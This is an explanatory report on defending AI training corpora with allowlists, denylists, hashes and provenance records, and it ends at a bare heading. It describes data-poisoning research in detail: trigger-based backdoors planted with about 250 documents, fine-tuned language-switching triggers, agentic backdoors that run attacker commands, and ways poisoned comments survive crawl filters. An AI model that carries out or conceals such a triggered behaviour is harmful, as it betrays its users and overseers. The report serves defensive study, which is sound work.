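# Source allowlists, denylists and provenance records for AI training data

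## What are source lists and provenance records meant to protect against?

Source allowlists, denylists and provenance records are security controls on the data that developers use to train AI models. An allowlist is a list of approved sources, and a developer who uses one rejects data from anywhere else. A denylist is a list of sources or items known to be bad, and everything not on it goes on to later checks. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Developers use these controls because a model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can influence how the model behaves.

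Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change how a model behaves. It may only make the model worse, or it may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a company trains a program to detect hostile network traffic, and an attacker adds a few hundred examples of attacks to the training data, all labelled "safe" and containing the same harmless-looking string. The program passes its tests because none of them contain the string, but it then classifies any attack that contains the string as safe.

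*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. The programme's teams learned to find and weaken some backdoors in finished models, but they could not be certain that they had cleaned a model completely. Reese and colleagues call full removal an unsolved problem, which is a strong reason to check the data used to train a model.

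### How a training corpus comes together

The training corpus is all the data a model learns from, at any stage. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of mostly public writing. In post-training, the developer then uses much smaller sets of example conversations, human ratings and graded tasks to turn the raw model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset. In this report, a data source is the unit that a developer can approve or block, such as a web domain, a dataset, a vendor, a contributor or a model that generates data.

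Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves raw pages. Many corpora begin from Common Crawl, a public archive of these pages. Extraction software strips out the menus and layout to leave plain text. The developer's filters then drop pages that come from blocked addresses, are in the wrong language, are too short or repetitive, or score badly on an automatic measure of quality.

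An outsider can get text into such a corpus by writing on the web, without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of the pages with simulated hostile ones, posting nothing on live sites, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, an openly published corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived every filter. Multiplying these three percentages gives about 0.13% of crawled documents. Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of Dolma 3, at 0.067% of its documents.

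The estimate depends on one set of filters, and it may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. Text in automatically placed adverts never reached the corpus, because the saved pages held only empty slots where the adverts would load. The comment result is still awkward for source lists, because a developer who approves a domain also approves everyone the domain allows to write on it.

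The people who assembled a downloaded dataset could have altered it, and so could anyone who later took over the account that hosts it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and someone who buys an expired domain can serve new content at an old address. Purchased data could have been altered by the vendor or by the vendor's suppliers, whom the developer may never see. User data, such as conversations and thumbs-up ratings, can come from anyone with an account. Human labels come from people, often outside contractors, who write or rank model answers. A model trained on text written by another model can pick up that model's faults.

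An employee with permission to edit the stored files, or an intruder who has stolen that permission, can also alter training data without getting past a crawler or filter. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment it arrives. It also asks them to handle user feedback as strictly as any other training data.

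### Hashes and signatures

Developers can detect changes to stored data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Under the widely used SHA-256 method, the text "hello" has a 64-character fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" has one beginning 185f8db3. A developer who records a dataset's hash on the day of download can compute it again on the day of training, and if the two match, the file is the same. Cryptographic hashes are designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

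A hash printed on a download page doesn't prove who published a dataset, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both the dataset and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem with a value showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. Suppose a university lab releases 10,000 exam questions and signs the file with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the lab has published elsewhere. If somebody changes one answer in a copy of the file, the check fails, and without the secret key they can't produce a new signature that passes. The check doesn't show whether the questions were any good when the lab signed them.

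A chain of custody is an unbroken provenance record, built from hashes and signatures, that lists who held or changed the data at each step and makes later alteration detectable.

### What each control settles

An allowlist limits collection to sources the developer has approved, so a page from an unapproved gardening forum stays out, however good it is. A denylist blocks sites and pages already known to be bad, so a hostile site registered last week will get through. A provenance record shows where a page came from, which crawl saved it and when, its hash, and which programs edited the text. The record blocks nothing on its own, but it lets the developer notice an altered copy and find everything that came from the forum if the forum later proves hostile.

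Content filters assess the text itself, not its origin. Graf and colleagues note that the usual ones score whole documents and were designed to remove poor writing, not to stop attacks, so a fluent, well-formatted lie can score well. Source controls can keep it out without anyone recognising it as false, but they will also admit a poisoned page from a respectable site. In practice, developers combine the approaches. The Dolma 3 process includes blocklists of web addresses among its first filters, and Graf and colleagues suggest also giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login.

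### How many poisoned documents are enough

How strict a source list needs to be depends on how much poisoned data it takes to do harm. Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the corpus, typically 0.1%. If the share is what matters, a larger corpus is harder to poison. To reach 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), an attacker would have to write and place 260 million poisoned ones.

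Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setting three times, for 72 models in all.

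Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. In one sample, the prompt was a fragment of a medical paper ending with the words "with the ever increasing cost". The 13-billion-parameter model continued with coherent text about healthcare and drug dosage. With the trigger added, it produced "sencNeulladCIN" and a run of stray symbols.

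The team scored the attack by measuring perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about the same.

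Results for fine-tuning were similar. When Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German at a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the full set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, intended to plant a hidden action in an agent, a model that operates software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore differed a good deal between the two behaviours, but their share of the data again explained little.

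When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, in the hundreds, rather than a fixed share of the corpus, a developer cannot rely on good data to dilute a few bad sources. One forum or careless vendor can hold 250 poisoned documents, and enlarging the corpus does not make them less effective. A larger corpus will probably draw on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to try. Imperfect filtering also helps less, because a filter that removes 70% of 1,000 poisoned documents still leaves 300.

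This applies to backdoors but not to every kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's general performance on clean text worsens as the poisoned share ε of its training data rises. They found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Dilution does protect against this kind of damage, so an attacker who wants to degrade a model generally has to supply an appreciable fraction of its data.

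Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test how many would get through a crawl, a filter or a source list. The behaviours they planted were simple, and they did not establish whether the backdoors would outlast realistic post-training. In their smaller trials, corrective fine-tuning removed most of the German-switching behaviour. However, the corrective examples targeted exactly that behaviour, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to use such examples. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

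Graf and colleagues (2026) calculate from their survival rates that an attacker would have to post roughly 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones through collection, which automated posting could manage. I would treat the match with the 250-document threshold as loose, though.

 The simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens.

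Results are mixed on how well post-training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over a rival. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison at 0.1% of tokens shifted the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. Less of the effect tended to survive in larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, again at 0.1%, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. When the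 trigger was a rare string, the larger agent's rate was only 10.5%. Scores on standard tests did not reveal the backdoor.

In the same experiments, 250 poisoned documents had no effect on this behaviour at any model size tested, so 250 should not be treated as a universal number. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of requests in a single run. With 50,000 in the same setting, the rate was 0.8%, so figures this low are mostly noise. Complex behaviour that must survive post-training seems to require many more poisoned documents than gibberish does. Even so, Hu and colleagues conclude that any account of an agent's security should include the provenance of its pretraining corpus, because clean post-training did not undo the earlier poisoning.

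Adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. The trained model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, requested under other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They attribute this to the contrast the clean lists supply, which lets the model tie the German to the name. A developer who tests a suspect batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing, and the backdoor could still form once the batch is added to the rest of the corpus. With too few poisoned lists, the backdoor did not form however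 much clean data the team added.

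## How is a list of approved sources drawn up and maintained?

Each entry on an allowlist records someone's decision about one source, and the source can change afterwards. Corpus builders have published some of their checks, which are mostly meant to settle copyright questions, and security agencies have published others. The named approver and expiry date in the procedure below come from how companies already manage permissions such as database access. Suppose an engineer wants to add the gardening forum, which has 10 million posts, to a developer's list.

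### The life of an entry

The engineer's proposal gives the forum's exact address, the reason for wanting it, who can post there, and whether the text would come from the developer's own crawl, the owner's export or somebody else's copy. Writing the address out in full avoids the errors that address patterns can introduce. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) published the patterns behind a pretraining corpus of 211 billion tokens. One of them, "regeringen.*", is meant to catch Scandinavian government sites, but the asterisk accepts any ending, and anyone can register that name under an ending no government has taken. The pattern also misses the Norwegian government's site, regjeringen.no, because the name is spelled differently.

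Next, a reviewer confirms who runs the site. For MixtureVitae, two authors looked up every government domain, either live or in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Two authors, one with a legal background, also read the terms of use for about 50 other sites. The team then extracted the matching pages from three existing web corpora and checked the results by hand. They still found spam sites whose names resembled approved ones, which a check of the addresses alone before collecting data would have missed, and added them to blocklists.

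The licence check is a copyright matter, but it makes the reviewer find out who wrote the text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", in which somebody reposts a work under a licence its owner never gave. Kandpal and colleagues accepted a source only when they were confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. A notice on the page doesn't establish this, since anyone can type one. Nguyen and colleagues also took pages from outside their list that contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". An attacker could meet that test by adding one line to a page. Kandpal and colleagues began with a similar search of 52 Common Crawl snapshots, but then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where all the content carried an open licence.

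The reviewer then reads a random sample of posts, looking for spam, copied pages and anything else that doesn't belong on a gardening site. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies advise organisations to check a dataset as far as they can before taking it in, keep suspicious data out of storage, and sign the dataset on arrival.

A named person, preferably not the engineer who proposed the forum, approves or refuses it and writes down why. The approval can carry conditions, such as admitting only posts more than a year old, so that moderators have had time to remove bad ones, or limiting the forum's share of the training mixture. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, gives an example mixture with 80% of the text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums.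 The group wants developers to protect the record of these proportions cryptographically, because an intruder who changed them could magnify the effect of a compromised source.

The approval should apply to one copy of the forum, collected on a stated date and identified by its hash. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each source's exact version, origin, hashes and token count, along with the processing steps. Posts written after the collection date stay out until somebody reviews a later copy. The developer also has to store the approved copy, because a link may stop working. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists several datasets that disappeared from public hosting after complaints, including the book collection Books3 and, for a time, the LAION image dataset.

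An approval with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. A set of digitised nineteenth-century books could reasonably go years between reviews, while a busy forum might need one every few months. Licences can also change. Kandpal and colleagues collected their data in late 2024 and warn that their licence information may not match later updates.

At re-review, the reviewer repeats the ownership check and compares a fresh copy of the source with the approved one. The NSA and its partners advise dataset maintainers to fetch their sources again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. On a live forum this would flag thousands of harmless edits, so the reviewer needs a way to narrow the search, such as starting with posts from new accounts.

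Removing a forum from the list stops future collection but leaves earlier copies in storage. Whoever removes it also has to find every corpus that contains those copies. The old entry should stay on file with the reason for its removal, or a colleague may propose the forum again.

### Approval by domain, dataset version or contributor

Approving a whole domain takes little work, because one decision covers millions of pages, including pages nobody has written yet. The approval also continues to apply if the domain changes hands. A reviewer can narrow the entry to part of a site. Nguyen and colleagues approved only the documentation folder of Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can upload models and datasets, but set no such limit on Wikipedia.

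Approving a specific version of a dataset fixes which files the decision covers and lets the developer detect any later change with a hash. The developer also accepts the choices of whoever assembled the dataset. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the open licence on large web corpora such as Dolma and FineWeb covers the collection as a whole and leaves the rights in each document with its author. Similarly, approving a corpus for security doesn't establish that each document is safe, because a reputable team can publish a corpus without having read most of it. A fixed version also becomes outdated and keeps any errors that the original sites have since corrected.

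Approving individual contributors works well on platforms where many unrelated people publish. Kandpal and colleagues wanted openly licensed speech from YouTube, but they rejected an existing collection, YouTube Commons, because they doubted its licence information. They picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed over 1.1 million videos, about 470,000 hours. Each decision covered about 550 videos on average, which took far less work than watching every video, though much more than approving YouTube as a whole. The method is less practical on a forum where most people post once or twice, and it fails if an attacker takes over an approved account.

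A developer can combine the three. For the gardening forum, that could mean approving the domain, specifying the exact copy by its hash, and excluding accounts with only a few posts. Excluding those accounts would lose some good answers from newcomers, but an attacker would have to build up many accounts before posting anything that could help the attack.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose that 250 of the forum's 10 million posts are poisoned, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments. A reviewer draws 4,000 posts at random. Each has a chance of 250 in 10 million, or 0.000025, of being poisoned, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is

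(1 − 0.000025)^4000 ≈ 0.905.

The reviewer therefore finds nothing about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned post, the sample would need about 120,000 posts. At a minute each, reading them would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned post on sight, which would be hopeless with number lists like those in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments.

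A clean sample does limit how common a fault is likely to be. If 4,000 random posts contain no spam, the reviewer can be 95% confident that spam makes up less than about 0.075% of the forum, a figure approximated by dividing 3 by the sample size. A forum of 10 million posts could still contain 7,500 bad ones, 30 times as many as the attacker needs. Sampling can therefore show whether a source is mostly gardening advice in readable English, or whether it meets a percentage limit, such as China's bar on sources in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

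A reviewer has a better chance of finding poisoned posts by sampling where they are more likely to be. Suppose all 250 poisoned posts came from accounts opened in the past year, and those accounts wrote 20,000 posts. One in 80 of those posts is poisoned, and a sample of 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An attacker could respond by using older accounts, or by putting ten posts in each of 25 sources. Whichever method the reviewer uses, the result applies only to the copy sampled. The developer should draw the sample, since a dishonest supplier could choose clean posts.

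### Corpora built from chosen sources

Several research teams have built whole pretraining corpora from selected sources, which gives some idea of what developers give up by using a strict list. Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, program code, government documents, old books and transcribed videos. They required the text to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, and they avoided text written by language models.

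Common Corpus, from Langlais and colleagues, is larger and multilingual, with about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. For old books and newspapers, the team drew only on institutions based in the United States or the European Union. Where they could not rely on an established institution's guarantee, they checked the author's dates and the age of the work themselves.

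MixtureVitae has a looser rule. Nguyen and colleagues accepted openly licensed and public-domain text, then added government websites that they judged low-risk despite their less certain copyright status. They also included a large amount of mathematics, code and question-answering material generated by AI models, provided both the model and its starting material were openly licensed.

All three are much smaller than the datasets used to train leading models. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with published figures, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus could supply between a seventh and an eighteenth of that without repetition. Developers usually fill most of the gap with general web crawls. For example, Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3.

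Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of corpus quality in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora, keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed. The scores below are average accuracy on 11 standard tests, mostly of English language understanding. FineWeb-Edu, the comparison corpus, is a general web crawl filtered for educational pages.

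| Corpus | What its makers accepted | Size in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Crawled pages that pass an educational-quality filter | 1.4 trillion | 0.57 |
| MixtureVitae | Openly licensed and low-risk text, plus model-written exercises | 0.21 trillion | 0.56 |
| Common Pile (filtered version) | Openly licensed text from 30 sources | About 1 trillion before filtering | 0.50 |
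| Common Corpus (English part) | Out-of-copyright and openly licensed text | 2 trillion in all languages | 0.47 |

The Common Pile and Common Corpus both scored clearly below FineWeb-Edu, the filtered crawl. They also scored below C4, an older crawl corpus, which got 0.55 under the same procedure. Two other filtered web corpora, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, did better than FineWeb-Edu.

MixtureVitae's near-tie is due in large part to two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which question-and-answer material seems to help. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions of their model on 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. Removing the instruction and mathematics material lowered accuracy on a test of school arithmetic problems from 0.47 to 0.03, while removing the web pages lowered it only to 0.41. A short list of websites can therefore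 work quite well if the developer adds many targeted exercises, but the developer then has to trust the people or models that wrote them.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the Common Pile at a larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens, and it beat models of similar size and training length, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. The newer Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from the choice of sources.

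These results measure what developers lose when they choose sources by copyright. A developer choosing for security could license newspapers and textbooks that all three teams had to leave out, and could refuse some open wikis that they accepted. That developer might lose more or less, and these experiments don't settle which.

### What a short list leaves out and lets in

Comma did worst on tests of everyday common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an ordinary scene. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because success on HellaSwag depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of any of these. Formal institutions tend to publish law, science and administration, so a list that favours them will include little about everyday activities such as cooking or mending a bicycle. Langlais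 and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, the general crawl from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and found less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names in common. They present Common Corpus as new material that can supplement a crawl, but a developer who used it to replace the crawl would lose much of the ordinary web.

Selecting by licence can also bring in sites where anyone can post, because such sites often put their users' writing under an open licence. The MixtureVitae list includes Wikipedia, Fandom (a host for fan-written encyclopedias) and PyPI, where programmers upload Python software with their own descriptions. The Common Pile includes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, comments from the code-sharing site GitHub, and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. These sources are useful, and many have active moderators, but a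 reviewer who approves one is approving its publishing process. The reviewer should therefore ask how quickly moderators remove bad material, whether new users can post at once, and whether the developer can collect only text that has remained on the site for some time.

If a site publishes articles with comments underneath, the developer can approve only the articles. The extraction software then has to remove the comments reliably, but the software that Graf and colleagues tested kept most of them.

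A shorter list also makes the developer depend more on each remaining source. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Sherman (2025) asks whether too few companies supply the training data for cybersecurity, and warns about single points of failure. With few suppliers, one careless publisher could affect many models at once. Encryption and access controls would not help because, as Sherman notes of poisoned data in general, they protect files from outsiders but do nothing about poison already in them.

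Publishers can also withdraw permission to crawl their sites. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, with the better sources affected most. A developer who relies on a handful of sites may have to replace one at short notice, with little time to check the new source.

Repetition adds to the dependence. To train for 1 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times. The 2-trillion-token run used some sources up to 16 times. A poisoned document in one of those sources would be repeated just as often. The experiments with 250 documents don't show whether training on one document 16 times does as much harm as training on 16 different documents, but a developer would be unwise to assume that repetition is harmless.

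### Are judgments about which domains to trust worth anything?

In guidance from May 2025, the NSA and its partners say of web crawls that "notional determinations of which domains to trust are ad-hoc and insufficient". They reason that a crawl has no curator to notice a hostile edit and no original version to compare a page with, and that pages routinely change so much that a large change is not a warning sign. They prefer to accept an item only when many different websites carry it.

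The published corpora partly support the objection. Langlais and colleagues built much of their science collection from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, while Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex for the Common Pile because they considered its licence data unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues used YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had also rejected. Competent teams reached opposite decisions about the same sources, even though they were judging licences, which are easier to check than whether a site might one day carry an attack.

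A documented decision need not be ad hoc. Two teams disagreed over OpenAlex, but because both published their rules, a third team can look at the evidence and decide which was right. A later reviewer can test an entry that has a stated reason, an expiry date and a fixed copy of the source, which supplies the missing original version. The list is still insufficient, as the agencies say. The sampling calculation alone shows that a careful reviewer will usually miss 250 poisoned posts in a large forum. But the list leaves an attacker fewer useful places to write than if any page on the web were allowed.

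Checking whether sites agree suits captions for widely copied pictures, the example the agencies give, but much useful text appears in only one place. An attacker with automated posting tools, like those Graf and colleagues consider, could also post the same false claim on many sites, so somebody would still have to decide which sites count as independent.

The same guidance tells organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, which also requires somebody to judge what counts as authoritative. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for such checks not to use web-crawled datasets at all until better ways of establishing trust exist.

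## How are lists of known-bad sources built, applied and kept current?

Developers who train on web crawls usually begin by dropping pages whose addresses match a denylist. The check takes little compute because the program reads only the address. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open models trained on Dolma 3, address filters took 1.68% of the time spent on basic filtering of the crawl. People made most of these lists to protect schools, offices and home computers, and corpus builders adopted them later.

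### Where the entries come from

Many corpus builders start from UT1, a collection of website lists that Fabrice Prigent maintains at a university in Toulouse. Schools are its usual users, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the OSCAR corpus. People and automated programs contribute entries, and Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week. Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists* describes a copy from October 2024 with 4.64 million entries for adult sites, about 135,500 for malware and 1,085 for fake news.

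The same copy of UT1 lists 4,574 press sites and 28 cooking sites, since an office may want to block those too. A developer therefore has to pick categories by hand. *FLUX* (2026) describes a web corpus that excludes any domain found in any blocklist category, a rule that would remove newspapers if all of UT1 were loaded.

Threat feeds, such as URLhaus from the security project abuse.ch, list addresses that spread malware or steal passwords. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search model that answers a query with a web address, and its team removed every address on URLhaus or any of five UT1 lists. Threat feeds are poor at catching poisoned text. A page of false gardening advice does not harm a visitor's computer, so URLhaus will list it only if the attacker also used the site to spread malware.

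Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of illegal images and share them with partners. A hash identifies the image itself, so it works wherever the file appears. LAION used such lists to clean its LAION-5B image dataset after release. A cryptographic hash misses resized copies, but perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look alike, can catch some of them.

Governments and researchers also compile lists. McLarty (2026), in *Updated Prohibited Technologies Domains*, reports that a Texas agency traced the internet assets of companies whose technology the governor had banned from state networks. It found 96,251 hostnames under 399 domains, and the Texas A&M University System blocked those domains. Each blocked domain covers about 240 hostnames on average, plus any the owner adds later. A European code of practice calls for AI developers to exclude sites that authorities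 have found to infringe copyright persistently. Investigators of propaganda publish the domains they uncover.

The remaining entries come from a developer's own checks, like the spam sites that the MixtureVitae team blocked.

### What the published filters remove

RefinedWeb, an English corpus built entirely from Common Crawl, has the best-documented filter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains taken from ten categories of the UT1 blocklist. About 99% of the domains were adult sites and about 1% were phishing sites. In a test on 832 million pages, 6.04 million matched the list.

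They then checked by hand every domain that had matched more than 4,000 times. They found fewer than 100 listed by mistake, but these included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they accounted for a significant portion of what the list removed. The team took them off the list. Checking the entries with the most matches is an efficient way to find errors that remove a lot of data, though it won't find a small, wrongly listed site that matched only 12 times.

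A second RefinedWeb filter checks the words in a page's address against three lists. A word on the strictest list blocks the page even inside a longer string, because some sites break up telltale words to escape filters. Penedo and colleagues kept short, ambiguous strings off this list, since one of them occurs in "Massachusetts". Words on the next list block a page only when they appear as whole words. Words on the mildest list, such as "webcam", block a page only when the address contains at least two of them, which spares many medical and legal pages.

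They also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and Reddit because they expected other developers to add those sources separately and wanted to avoid duplicates. Someone who copied the complete list without its reasons would also block Wikipedia, so the list should give a reason for each entry.

Later corpora reused much of this work. Hugging Face's FineWeb filters pages by URL first, and its datasheet in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce adult and toxic content. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor, starts from the same filtered crawl, so one blocklist covers every language. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, also used UT1's malware, phishing and fake-news categories.

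| Project | What the filter checked | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (trial, before corrections) | 4.6 million domains | 0.73% of 832 million pages |
| *Olmo 3* | Banned words taken from the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists | 0.9% of 252.6 billion documents |
| *FLUX* | UT1 domains and three word lists | About 0.34% of tokens |
| *Octen-WebGR* | Five UT1 categories, URLhaus, and addresses containing an email address or credential | 2.6% of 201 million addresses |

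The *FLUX* figure is doubtful because its percentages fit a total of about 6.4 billion tokens, but the same table gives an input of 425 billion, which would make the share about 0.005%. *Octen-WebGR* screened a table of web addresses people had clicked, not a training corpus, and most of what it removed was adult material.

All four shares are small compared with what later filters removed. Basic filtering as a whole removed 84.9% of documents in *Olmo 3*. A filter could catch 250 poisoned documents without visibly changing any of these percentages, so a low share isn't a fault in itself. But these teams measured how much the filters removed, and did not plant poisoned pages to see how many got through.

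Unwanted pages remain. *Harnessing Webpage UIs for Text-Rich Visual Understanding* (2024) visited sites from FineWeb and used a language model to check them. The model flagged about 10% as harmful or invalid, a figure that includes pages that had stopped working.

### How a program matches an address

Suppose a crawler has saved a page at "Example-Garden.Blogspot.com/2026/05/%74omatoes.html#comments". If a blocklist contains the same page as "example-garden.blogspot.com/2026/05/tomatoes.html", a program that compares the two addresses letter by letter will miss the match. Browsers and crawlers handle such differences in broadly similar ways.

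1. The program normalises the address. It puts the hostname in lower case, turns the code "%74" back into "t", and drops everything from the "#" onwards, which leaves "example-garden.blogspot.com/2026/05/tomatoes.html".
2. It finds the registrable domain, the part that somebody can register. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses* defines this as a public suffix plus one more label. In "news.example.co.uk", the suffix is "co.uk" and the registrable domain is "example.co.uk".
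3. It tests the full hostname, then each parent domain, and combines each with the full path and the folders above it. Google's *URLs and Hashing*, which describes the Safe Browsing service, allows up to five versions of the host and six of the path, so at most 30 strings.
4. If several rules match, it applies the most specific. Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format* prefers the longest matching hostname, then the longest matching path, and allows the page if nothing matches. This lets a developer block a site and still admit one reviewed folder.
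5. It logs the address, the rule that matched, the version of the list, the date and the decision.

The tomato page produces eight strings if the program counts "blogspot.com" as a parent. The program combines each of the two hostnames with the full path, the top of the site, "/2026/" and "/2026/05/". A crawler plugin from Apache uses a simpler order, checking rules for exact hosts before rules for whole domains.

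Safe Browsing compares SHA-256 hashes of these strings. To protect users' privacy, its online search accepts only the first four bytes of each hash. Four bytes allow 4.3 billion values, so a list of 4.6 million entries would cover about 0.1% of them. In a crawl the size of the one in *Olmo 3*, checking one string per document would wrongly flag roughly 270 million documents. A developer who holds the whole list does not need shortened hashes and should compare full ones.

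A log of addresses and rules would help restore sites that were blocked by mistake. Penedo and colleagues saved no intermediate outputs from the final production run because of the storage cost, so restoring a site would mean returning to the original crawl. The log would show which pages to fetch, and it takes far less space than the pages themselves.

### Blocking one blog on a shared domain

Blogspot gives each user a subdomain, so "example-garden.blogspot.com" and "example-scam.blogspot.com" can have unrelated owners. The Public Suffix List has a private section for domains like this, and it includes "blogspot.com", according to a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker. A program that uses this section treats each blog as a separate registrable domain. ICANN's *The Public Suffix List* (2020) notes that some programs focus on the official section instead, which would lead them to treat all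 the blogs as one site.

*FLUX* looks up only the registrable domain. If the software ignores the private section of the Public Suffix List, it looks up "blogspot.com" for every Blogspot blog, so an entry for "example-scam.blogspot.com" never matches, and this can go unnoticed.

Suppose a crawl holds a million pages from the shared domain, including 500 poisoned ones spread evenly over 50 blogs, and the list's maintainer knows of 20 of those blogs. Blocking the whole domain removes all 500 poisoned pages and 999,500 clean ones. Blocking only the 20 known blogs removes 200 poisoned pages and leaves 300, which is more than the 250 that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments. The attacker can also open new blogs that the list doesn't yet cover.

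Penedo and colleagues accepted the second kind of risk. They took blogging platforms off their blocklist, and Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr were among the largest sources in the finished corpus. A more cautious developer could block the shared domain and add exceptions for reviewed blogs, which amounts to an allowlist for that host. Someone would have to review the blogs, and most would probably stay blocked.

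### The Pravda network

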